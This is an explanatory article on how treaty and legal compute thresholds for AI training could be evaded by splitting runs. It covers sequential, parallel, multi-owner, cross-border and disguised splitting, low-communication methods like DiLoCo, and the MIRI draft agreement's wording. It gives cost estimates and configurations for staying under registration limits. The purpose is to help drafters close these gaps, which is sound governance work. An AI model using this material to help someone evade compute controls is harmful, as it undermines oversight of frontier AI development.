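# Treaty clauses against splitting AI training to stay under compute thresholds

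## How training thresholds work and how splitting gets under them

A compute threshold is an amount of computing above which a legal duty or ban applies to training an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Governments have written such thresholds into their own rules since 2023, and researchers have proposed an international agreement that would use one as a hard ceiling. The obvious way around such a ceiling is to split the training into parts that each stay under the threshold, even though the total exceeds it. A treaty clause against splitting has to specify which parts count together toward the threshold, without restricting the many companies that own computers in several places for ordinary reasons.

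No treaty that caps AI training is publicly known to be in force as of early October 2026. The proposal discussed most often below is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published its text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, where they conceded that the political will for it did not exist. Rahman (2026) still treated it as a proposal in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and called it the most restrictive in the literature. The thresholds that have had legal force so far come from the European Union, the United States and California.

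### What a training run is and how to count it

A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, computers feed the model a batch of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), compare its predictions with the tokens that came next, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A training run repeats this cycle, usually for weeks or months. Most of the computation happens in pre-training, the long first phase on general data. Shorter phases of post-training, which include fine-tuning, then adapt the model to conversation, coding or other uses.

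Training an AI model consists of arithmetic, and one step of that arithmetic is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP measure the total amount of computation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP and FLOP/s are easy to confuse in a legal text, and a clause that confuses them will not work.

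The usual estimate of a training run's compute is C = 6ND, where C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is there because each token takes roughly two operations per parameter to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and roughly four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of text therefore takes 6 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^11, or 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, the total is a hundred times larger, at 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

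An inspector who knows nothing about the model can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that peak they achieve (the utilisation) and the running time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's research service, sets out both methods and discusses using agreement between them to check what developers declare.

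### Why rules count computing

Regulators want to limit danger, and training compute is the available stand-in for it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they say nobody can predict that with confidence before training it. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, developers can estimate it before they start, and a cloud company can check it without reading a customer's code. Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP leaves universities and small firms unaffected. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned reports an estimate by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, now at least two years old, that a training run costs $7–10 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70–100 million at 10^26.

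Erben and colleagues find that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, because developers now get gains from letting a model compute longer when it answers and from training on text that other models wrote. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the pre-training compute. Scher and colleagues also rely on an estimate that better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about three every year.

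How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. Pistillo and colleagues want it as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. Erben and colleagues would use it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, but advise against using it to track a fixed level of capability over the years. A treaty ceiling has to do almost exactly that, because a training run just under the limit must still be safe some years after the treaty is signed. Scher and colleagues try to address this by banning research into better training methods and setting the ceiling low, at 10^24 FLOP, below the 3×10^24 used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. If some of that research continued despite the ban, the ceiling would become outdated however well the clause on splitting worked.

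### Thresholds on runs and thresholds on hardware

A threshold can apply to a training run, measured by its total FLOP, or to a cluster (a connected group of chips), measured by its capacity.

| Instrument | Threshold on the run | Threshold on the hardware | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP, cumulative | None | Presumption of high-impact capabilities; notification, evaluation, incident reports, cybersecurity | These duties apply since August 2025 |
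| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | None | Transparency and incident reports; penalties up to $1 million | Enacted 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | 10^20 operations per second, with networking above 100 Gbit/s | Reports to the federal government | In effect October 2023 to January 2025 |
| Draft agreement of Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training); approval and monitoring above 10^22 | 16 H100-equivalents | Registration and monitoring of the hardware | Proposal |

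An H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to one H100, a data-centre chip made by NVIDIA. At 16-bit precision an H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so the American order's hardware threshold was roughly 100,000 H100s, about six thousand times the figure in the draft agreement. A cluster just under the American threshold, running at half its peak, could have completed a training run of 10^26 operations in a little over three weeks, so the hardware threshold did little to back up the threshold on training runs. Its main use was to identify the largest facilities, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) noted that it would miss some clusters able to train frontier models. Harned points out a second gap, which is that the order counted only capacity inside a single data centre. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used the same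 cluster figures but dropped that condition.

In the draft agreement, the two kinds of threshold depend on each other much more heavily. Scher and colleagues consider 16 H100s running at 50% utilisation and 8-bit precision, a coarser number format in which the chip runs about twice as fast. Together the chips deliver about 1.6×10^16 FLOP/s, reaching 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. An owner of 16 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can thus pass the monitoring threshold in about a week without registering anything. The time needed to reach the ban threshold is supposed to keep that owner from crossing it.

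If the links between sites didn't slow training, two sites of that size working on the same model would need one year, and four would need six months. No single site would exceed the hardware threshold. The links do slow training, but Rahman's simulations suggest that developers could still exceed every run threshold in the table using only sites below the registration limit, though the penalty grows steeply with scale.

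Even the two-year wait protects less than it seems to. A very long run makes little sense while chips, algorithms and budgets improve quickly, because a rival who starts later with better tools will finish first. Rahman expresses the longest sensible run as T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I), where the terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At recent rates, T is about four and a half months. Under a treaty that held growth to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, it would be about 740 days. Rahman settled on those treaty rates as assumptions in correspondence with the treaty's drafters, but it is hard to dispute that the more a treaty slows progress, the more worthwhile a long run becomes. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) assume that developers will not wait longer than about 18 months and regard three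 years or more as effectively safe, so by their measure two years is a thin margin.

Lowering the hardware threshold would lengthen the wait, and Scher and colleagues leave open the possibility of lowering it to 8 H100-equivalents. They also think sites with fewer than 100 chips may already be quite hard to find. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, keeping capability capped at the same level would require lowering the limit from 16 chips to about 5 after one year and to fewer than 2 after two years.

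### Five ways to split

Seferis and Fist consider splitting in sequence the most straightforward and economical method, since the technical work hardly changes. A developer stops a run short of the threshold, keeps the partly trained model, and begins a "new" run from it, perhaps with a different cloud company. Four runs of 3×10^24 FLOP each add up to 1.2×10^25, which is over the European threshold, though each run is well below it. This avoids a threshold that authorities apply to each run separately, but not a hardware threshold, because using the same 16 chips for ten successive runs doesn't change the number of chips.

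Splitting training in parallel also saves time. Several sites each train a copy of the model on different data and periodically merge the changes. Normally, the copies exchange data about as large as the model itself after every step, so companies put their chips in one building with very fast connections. Low-communication training methods reduce the need for this by making the exchanges less frequent or compressing the data. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś and colleagues (2025) judge that these methods make parallel splitting significantly more feasible than before, but are uncertain how likely anyone is to try it.

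A developer can also split a training run so that the pieces appear to belong to different owners. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) describes customers who break up their work across cloud accounts, providers or clusters. Shell companies can be used for the same purpose. The computation is still an ordinary sequential or parallel split, and only the names on the contracts differ. Heim and colleagues think a single provider can fairly easily spot a run spread over its own data centres. To spot a run spread across several providers, the providers would have to share customer information, which raises problems of commercial secrecy and competition law.

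They also argue that splitting is harder when a threshold sits just above today's largest models. If the next generation needs ten times as much computing, an evader must recruit more than ten providers, and few companies have capacity on that scale. This argument works well for a threshold like the American one, but poorly for a treaty whose ceiling lies below models that already exist. Under such a treaty, an evader could split training across sets of 16 chips without involving any large provider.

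Splitting among countries means doing some or all of the training where the rule does not apply. Heim and colleagues expect strict rules in one country to push high-risk projects towards places with less scrutiny, and note that customers can use data centres remotely. Harned describes how a company might get around the EU AI Act. It trains a large model with more than 10^25 FLOP and never sells it in Europe, but uses it to teach a smaller model, below the threshold, which it does sell there. This may not work legally, because the Act also allows authorities to classify models by capability.

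The fifth way is to disguise some of the training as work the rule does not count, such as answering users' queries or running a scientific simulation, so that only part of the total is counted. Seferis and Fist point out that a disguise can add activity on top of the training but cannot reduce the computing that the training needs. A rule based on capacity and total operations is harder to evade than one that relies on the customer's description.

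An evader could combine several of these methods, for example by training a model in sequential runs under different company names in two countries. A clause that covered only one of these three kinds of splitting would leave the other two open.

Distillation on its own and combining finished models both differ from splitting, which conceals the total compute of one training effort without changing it much. Harned describes a system of six openly available models that beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on one benchmark by working on each other's answers. None of the six had taken 10^26 FLOP to train, and nobody had concealed a larger run. A drafter may well want to restrict such systems, but a rule about adding up the pieces of a run is poorly suited to that.

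### Where "compute structuring" comes from

Researchers call splitting "compute structuring", after a financial offence. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and structuring means breaking up a sum across accounts or days to stay below that figure. The comparison goes back at least to 2023, when *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim) warned that developers might break a large project into sub-projects below a reporting threshold, and that one customer might pose as several. Heim and colleagues wrote of "structuring training runs" across providers in 2024. Kryś and colleagues used "compute structuring" as a section heading in 2025, and Seferis and Fist used it in the title of their paper.

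Egan and Heim also report that regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duty from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 then led to a sharp rise in reports and more evasive behaviour from customers. The absence of known splitting under today's AI thresholds, which mostly require paperwork, is therefore weak evidence of what developers would do under a ban.

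Splitting a training run differs from splitting a bank deposit because ten deposits of $1,000 always add up to $10,000, while ten unconnected small training runs produce only ten small models. To get one large model, the developer has to pass partly trained parameters from one run to the next or exchange updates between sites. The amount of computing lost in doing so determines how far the developer can split the training.

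## Judging how large a model can be trained across scattered sites

Splitting a training run between sites reduces efficiency only slightly if the sites seldom exchange data, but greatly if they must exchange it constantly, as standard training requires. Since 2023, researchers have published methods that cut this traffic by a factor of hundreds or thousands, with a small loss of quality in experiments that mostly involved fewer than 20 sites. For hundreds or thousands of sites, the only evidence comes from simulations.

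### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In data-parallel training, the standard method, each group of chips has its own copy of the model. At each step, every group processes its share of the batch and computes a gradient, the list of parameter changes that would reduce the error. The groups then average their gradients and apply the same change, so their copies stay identical. No group can begin the next step until it has the average.

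A gradient contains one number for each of the model's parameters, and a large run takes hundreds of thousands of steps. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates the resulting communication time for DeepSeek-V3 in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The model has 671 billion parameters and took about 235,000 steps to train. A home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, one exchange of 32-bit gradients would take about eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years. Data centres avoid the problem with links of 400 gigabits per second or more, several thousand times faster. They also have to keep every chip in step, because one slow or broken chip holds up all the others.

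### DiLoCo step by step

Most of the newer methods descend from DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. One round goes as follows:

1. Every site starts from the same copy of the model, with parameters θ, and takes its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for H steps, called inner steps, using an ordinary training algorithm. The copies drift apart.
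3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ. This difference is the pseudo-gradient. It serves as a gradient in the next steps, although it sums up H steps of training.
4. The k sites exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ)/k.
5. A second algorithm uses Δ to update the shared model. This outer update has momentum, meaning that part of the previous round's movement carries over. Every site receives the new θ and the next round begins.

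If the outer update simply subtracted Δ from θ, the result would be the plain average of the copies. Momentum gave clearly better models.

The main experiment trained a model of 150 million parameters across eight sites, which communicated every 500 steps instead of every step, as in data-parallel training. The final model was slightly better than a data-parallel one trained with the same compute and time, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 15.02 against 15.30. Communicating every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Going from 8 sites to 64, each doing as much work as before, used eight times the compute but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. The largest model in these tests had 400 million parameters.

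DiLoCo's settings cover a continuous range between two familiar practices. With H = 1 and simple algorithms for both updates, it is ordinary data-parallel training, while with a single round it amounts to training several models separately and averaging them once at the end. There is no technical point at which one run on many sites becomes many runs with a merger, which is awkward for any clause that uses the words "a training run" to define which compute is counted together.

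Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured how the loss of quality changes with model size, with the total amount of training text held fixed and H set to 30. With eight copies, the final error was 3.9% higher than in data-parallel training for a model of 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. With two copies, the penalty had disappeared by 2.4 billion, and runs at 4 and 10 billion parameters confirmed the trend. The penalty grows with the number of sites and shrinks with the size of the model. Error falls slowly as compute rises, so a 1% difference in error corresponds to a much larger difference in compute. Epoch AI equates the results for eight copies to a loss of about a third of the compute.

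### How much data the sites exchange

Covenant-72B, a model that volunteers trained over the internet, makes a convenient worked example. It has 72.7 billion parameters. At 32 bits each, one full gradient or pseudo-gradient comes to 291 gigabytes. The sites exchanged updates every 30 steps, so the fair comparison is what one site would have to send in 30 steps:

| Method | Calculation | Data sent by one site |
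|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 30 × 291 GB | 8.7 TB |
| DiLoCo, H = 30 | 1 × 291 GB | 291 GB |
| DiLoCo, H = 30, with compression | 291 GB ÷ 146 | 2 GB |

The compression figure comes from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). Their software divides the pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block, rounded to 2 bits, with 12 more bits to mark each one's position. Each block therefore takes 896 bits instead of 131,072. Each site keeps a running record of what it left out and adds most of it to later updates, so little information is permanently lost. Together the two savings come to a factor of about 4,400. A site receives more than it sends because it collects updates from up to 19 others, but that is still only about 38 GB.

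In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled comparison on a much smaller model, with 1 billion parameters trained on 25 billion tokens. Data-parallel training exchanged 441 terabytes between sites and their method exchanged 1.1, with practically the same final error. They estimate that over a link of 1 gigabit per second, the first would take 109 hours and the second 53 minutes.

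### What Streaming DiLoCo and Decoupled DiLoCo add

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic, but the sites still exchange data in bursts, and every site waits during each one. Streaming DiLoCo, the 2025 method, spreads out the burst by sending a few layers at a time. The sites also keep training while the data travels, and they round the numbers they send to 4 bits. In a simulation of models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second were enough to keep the chips busy 95% of the time, while data-parallel training needed 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The required speed hardly grew with model size, because a larger model also spends longer computing between exchanges. The method's main training experiments used only two sites.

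But every site still has to keep pace with the others. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Each group of chips trains at its own speed and sends its updates to a central program, which runs on ordinary processors. Once a minimum number of groups has reported (one is enough), the program waits briefly for others, then merges the updates, giving more weight to groups that have processed more text. A group that drops out can rejoin later and pick up the current model.

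*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. With eight groups of chips, its method worked about as well as data-parallel training for models of up to 9 billion parameters. In a test that simulated breakdowns at the rate expected among 1.2 million chips, the eight groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, against 58% for a conventional system that could also drop faulty chips. Two generations of Google's chips also trained one model together without loss of quality, even though the slowest groups ran 18% behind the fastest.

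Google wants this for its own data centres, where it has old and new chips in many places. The same features matter for enforcing a treaty, because closing one site would not stop such a run and an evader could use older chips to reach the number needed. But these were well-maintained facilities with one owner, on links at least 20 times faster than a slow home connection. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, argues that DiLoCo's exchanges still send a lot of data and are fragile on poor links. Its own method was tested on models of up to about a billion parameters.

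### What developers have trained this way

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* uses "distributed" for one company linking its own data centres and "decentralised" for many owners pooling their machines. Google's experiments are distributed in this sense. The public evidence on decentralised training comes mainly from a few open projects, whose models Lidin and colleagues tested alongside models trained on single clusters. The table gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects on which guessing scores 25%. The compute figures are calculated from C = 6ND, except those for INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B.

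| Model | Setting | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | One cluster | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 41.7% |
| K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% |
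| LLaMA-2-70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 across up to 14 sites with eight H100s each. The sites exchanged 8-bit updates every 100 steps and spent about 82% of their time computing. The resulting model was weaker than one Meta had trained in a single cluster with similar compute. Consilience, a model from Nous Research, did no better than guessing at the stage tested.

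Covenant-72B is the real success. Anyone could join the training run, and at least 70 different participants did, with about 17 contributing to an average round. A scoring program tested each update on sample text and discarded the poor ones. The model roughly matched LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model, on MMLU with little more than half the compute, though it was about four points behind on two tests of everyday reasoning. The training data differed, so this comparison cannot show how much decentralisation hurt performance, but it rules out a crippling loss at that size. Lidin and colleagues also report that the sites spent only 70 seconds exchanging data after every 20 minutes of computing, but that figure does not fit the link speeds they state, so it is better not to rely on it.

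Rahman described Covenant-72B in 2026 as the largest published run of the DiLoCo type. It used about half the compute allowed by the draft agreement's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, but its sites were slightly too big to escape registration. Each had at least eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips, equivalent to about 18 H100s on the chip speeds Rahman uses, and the draft's limit is 16. INTELLECT-1 better illustrates the gap in the draft. If no two of its participants shared a building, every site had half the hardware that would trigger registration, and together they completed six times the 10^22 FLOP above which the draft requires approval and monitoring. They did so openly and the model was poor, but the run is evidence from practice, not just simulation, that the basic manoeuvre works.

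### How fast the scale is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the largest decentralised training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the largest runs of any kind have grown 5-fold a year. At the end of 2025, the largest decentralised runs were still about 1,000 times smaller. If both trends held, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI does not expect that to happen this decade, because volunteers and small companies will struggle to assemble enough chips. It uses two earlier networks to estimate how far decentralised training could grow. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, had enough capacity at its peak for a run of about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3×10^27 FLOP. These comparisons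 suggest that present networks could grow somewhere between 30-fold and 3,000-fold.

That range is too wide to be a very useful forecast. A treaty drafter also needs a different estimate, of when training across scattered sites will pass a fixed compute ceiling, regardless of where the frontier is. Covenant-72B would have reached 10^24 FLOP with twice the compute, and at a growth rate of 20-fold a year, compute doubles in less than three months. Someone evading a treaty could not recruit in public as these projects do, but would not need a new technique.

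### What Rahman's model estimates

Rahman built a simulator to estimate what an evader would have to spend if every site stayed within 16 H100-equivalents and had an internet connection of 100 megabits per second. It starts from the operations the chips perform, C_throughput, and discounts them twice:

C_local = C_throughput × η

C_quality = C_local × χ

C_local is the compute that would have given the same result in a single cluster. The efficiency η is itself a product, η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act, with these factors:

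- η_H covers the drift of copies between exchanges. Rahman models it as 1 − α log₁₀H, where α falls as models grow. For 250 billion parameters and H = 50 it is about 0.91.
- η_comp covers the damage from compressing updates. After Covenant-72B, Rahman set it at 0.99 for 150-fold compression.
- η_rep covers the loss from averaging copies that have learned from different text. It ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 and does most of the damage in most of the runs modelled.
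- η_act applies only when a model is too big for one site and several sites each hold some of its layers. They must then pass compressed intermediate results to each other over the internet.

The over-training penalty χ arises because a small site's memory limits the size of the model it can hold. An evader with many sites therefore trains that model on far more text than is efficient. The usual benchmark is the "Chinchilla" rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. A developer who exceeds it many times over would have got a better model from the same compute by making the model larger. Because of this memory constraint, Rahman proposes adding a memory limit to the treaty's hardware threshold.

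The cheapest configurations that reach the three main thresholds are as follows. The column for operations performed comes from dividing C_local by η.

| Threshold | Sites | Operations performed | C_local | C_quality | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (draft agreement) | 2 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 (EU AI Act) | 34 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
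| 10^26 (California SB 53) | 4,706 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

The first tenfold increase in compute raises the cost about 20-fold, and the second raises it more than 120-fold. The model from the 10^26 run would also be over-trained by a factor of 51 and no better than one trained efficiently in a single cluster with a fifth of the compute. Rahman thinks χ penalises modest over-training too heavily, since developers often choose it because small models are cheaper to use, but that reasoning hardly applies to a factor of 51.

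Drafters must also choose which of the three compute columns the threshold refers to. The 34-site run counts as 2.7×10^25 FLOP by operations performed, 10^25 by the equivalent in one cluster, and less than that by what the model is worth. An inspector can work out only the first from chips and running time. Under that measure, a split run reaches the threshold sooner than an efficient one because it needs more operations for the same result.

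These costs cover hardware only, not electricity, premises or staff, and they assume that the evader will wait up to 740 days. Rahman says that the configurations would still exceed the thresholds by wide margins in six months. That cannot be right for the two-site case, which would complete only about 3×10^23 FLOP in that time. To finish in six months, an evader would need at least three times the hardware, which would still cost only several million dollars, well within the means of a medium-sized company. Connection speed makes a larger difference at the next threshold, 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $13 million to reach at 1 gigabit per second, $119 million at 30 megabits and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits.

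Rahman acknowledges that extrapolation is the weak point. The main efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, and the simulator extrapolates from these to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. The uncertainty is even greater when several sites share one model. For a model spread over eight sites at a time, more cautious assumptions about η_act cut the quality-adjusted compute of 2,000 sites by about half.

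How much this matters depends on the threshold. The estimate for 10^24 uses two copies of a model with 91 billion parameters, which is well inside the tested range. Covenant-72B was nearly as large and used ten times as many sites, and Charles and colleagues found evidence that larger models are affected less. There is little reason to think this estimate is off by more than a small multiple. The estimate for 10^25 needs about twice as many copies as the experiments had. Epoch AI's own rule provides a rough check. It puts the loss at a third at eight sites, and Epoch extends it to a six-fold loss at 10,000. On that curve, 34 sites would keep about half their compute, while Rahman's model gives 37%. The $3.8 billion estimate for 10^26 could be far too high or far too low, because it assumes thousands of sites and nobody has tried anything like that.

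### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning spread more easily

All of this concerns pre-training, the phase that involves the most communication between sites. Reinforcement learning, which developers now use to improve a model's reasoning, needs less. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training then makes the better attempts more likely. Most of the computation goes into writing the attempts. A site that does this needs a copy of the model but no contact with other sites doing the same, and it sends back only text. Its copy can be two to five updates out of date, so it can keep writing while a new version downloads.

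Epoch AI's example is INTELLECT-2, in which Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model, with attempts generated on more than 800 machines. Generating the attempts took four times as much compute as training the model on them. Prime Intellect ran the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting, so using one cluster is evidently still more convenient. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researcher Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, cautions that people understand reinforcement learning at scale much less well than pre-training.

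Fine-tuning is easier to spread across sites mainly because it takes so little compute. An evader who starts from an existing model needs fewer steps and less hardware, and may not need to split the work at all. The 16 chips that take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP would reach the draft agreement's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days at a single unregistered site. A clause on splitting cannot prevent this, but it can make clear whether the compute used to write attempts at 800 other sites counts towards the total, which a drafter thinking of pre-training could easily leave out.

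### Do compute thresholds survive?

The policy writer Dean Ball argued that compute thresholds probably do not work in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after the veto of SB 1047 in 2024. He made the familiar point that efficiency gains make any fixed threshold outdated, and added that cheaper chips make more and more small companies subject to it. He also pointed out that if the threshold for checking cloud customers is published, evaders know exactly how small to make each piece of a split training run. He expected decentralized training to improve because nearly everyone in AI wants it to. Large companies are short of electricity at any one location, start-ups and universities would like to pool their chips, and Chinese developers have to make do with the chips that export controls still allow them.

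Ball was unsure whether training could span data centres with different owners, how many facilities a developer could divide it among, and whether different types of chip could work together. Covenant-72B, which had 70 or more participants, has since shown clearly that training can span different owners. Decoupled DiLoCo largely settles the question of mixing chips, at least for two generations of one company's chips. The evidence on the number of facilities still extends only to a few dozen.

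Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, compute governance researchers whom Transformer interviewed, reply that scattering the chips does not change who can afford them. Only about a dozen companies own data centres that could supply a frontier run, even across several locations. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers can see who rents large amounts of computing power. Chips are scarce, each facility would still be large, and the fibre-optic cables between sites would be hard to hide.

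The point about cables no longer holds, at least for runs of Covenant-72B's size, which need no special ones. Whether the point about ownership holds depends on the threshold. Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. Rahman's configuration for 10^26 FLOP would take about 75,000, or one in every 200, and a buyer of that many would struggle to go unnoticed. The configuration for 10^25 FLOP takes 544, and the one for 10^24 takes 32, or about two in every million.

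Thresholds like California's therefore depend on concentrated ownership for protection, because a rich developer with a few large data centres could split a 10^26-operation run without much technical difficulty. At a ceiling as low as the draft agreement's, Ball is closer to the truth, and enforcement has to rely on finding small groups of chips and on a rule that counts them together.

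## Reading the treaty wording already proposed

The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has a rule for counting small groups of chips together. It forbids training one model across several unregistered sites, although an inspector who found one of those sites would struggle to prove the violation. The draft limits each training run separately and has no article for adding up compute across successive runs.

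Scher and colleagues published the text in November 2025 and have amended it since. They present it as an illustration, call its numbers guesses, and expect negotiators to rewrite it.

### Which chips form a cluster

Article II defines a covered chip cluster as "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or accelerator memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips). Chips count as a networked cluster if they are "physically co-located", have more than 25 gigabits per second of total bandwidth between separate machines, or are "networked to perform workloads together". A state must place covered clusters in declared and monitored facilities.

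The draft does not define co-location, but one of its examples is three servers with eight H100s each "residing in the same building". This suggests that chips in the same building count together, even if they have different owners and are not connected. It is less clear whether two groups of 12 chips in neighbouring buildings would count together.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains the bandwidth figure. The drafters wanted a speed slower than the links between AI servers but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. They assumed that training over slower connections was impractical. The sites in Rahman's simulations use 100 megabits per second, 1/250 of the proposed figure.

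The third link has no minimum speed and no maximum distance. If two sites with 16 H100s each train one model together, they form a cluster of 32, which the state must register. Sites that jointly answer users' queries would also count, because "workloads" include more than training.

The opening words, "any set of AI chips", are too broad. Read literally, they cover all the chips in a city, which would make the three links unnecessary. In their commentary on Article V, Scher and colleagues refer to "sets of interconnected chips". This is evidently what they mean, and a redraft should use those words.

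The draft therefore prohibited joint training across small sites from the start, but as MIRI puts it, "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable". An inspector can check on the spot whether chips share a building, whereas the third link depends on what chips at other addresses are doing. An office with 16 H100s is lawful on its own, and the owner can deny any connection to other sites. Better wording for the third link would not solve this, because the problem is proving the connection.

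### The memory limit added in 2026

Rahman proposed adding a memory threshold, which an inspector can check at a single site. The original definition measured only computing capacity, which favours chips with a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty of NVIDIA's older A100 chips come to 15.8 H100-equivalents, just under the limit, but have 4,000 GB of memory, more than three times as much as 16 H100s. A site like that can hold a much larger model, which reduces the waste from over-training a small one. Rahman's proposal would cover any cluster with more than 1,280 GB, the memory of 16 H100s, and MIRI announced the change in April 2026. Rahman estimates that it reduces the largest model that one unregistered site can hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion.

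Rahman also estimates that an evader would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and that a 10^25 FLOP model would cost roughly 50% more. The MIRI post, published a month before the paper, gives the same figure for sites but says the change "nearly doubles the cost" of frontier-scale training. The site and cost estimates are hard to reconcile. In Rahman's model, a site with 16 H100s, which the amendment still allows, costs about $0.8 million, against $0.9 million for a site with 16 GH200s (a similar NVIDIA chip with more memory). Five times as many sites would therefore cost more than four times as much, so the two estimates probably describe different cases. Even a doubling would only raise the cost from $31 million to about $60 million, which would not stop a rich developer.

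The table applies the new limit to the cheapest configurations that Rahman found before the amendment, assuming connections of 100 megabits per second.

| Compute reached | Sites | Chips per site | Memory per site | Hardware cost | Above the memory limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 16 H100 | 1,280 GB | $1.6 million | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10^24) | 7 | 16 GH200 | 2,304 GB | $6.3 million | Yes |
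| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | 16 GH200 | 2,304 GB | $31 million | Yes |
| GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) | 101 | 16 GH200 | 2,304 GB | $91 million | Yes |
| Llama 3.1-405B (3.8 × 10^25) | 625 | 50 A100 | 4,000 GB | $441 million | Yes |
| GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25) | 2,880 | 16 H100 | 1,280 GB | $2.3 billion | No |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | 16 H100 | 1,280 GB | $3.8 billion | No |

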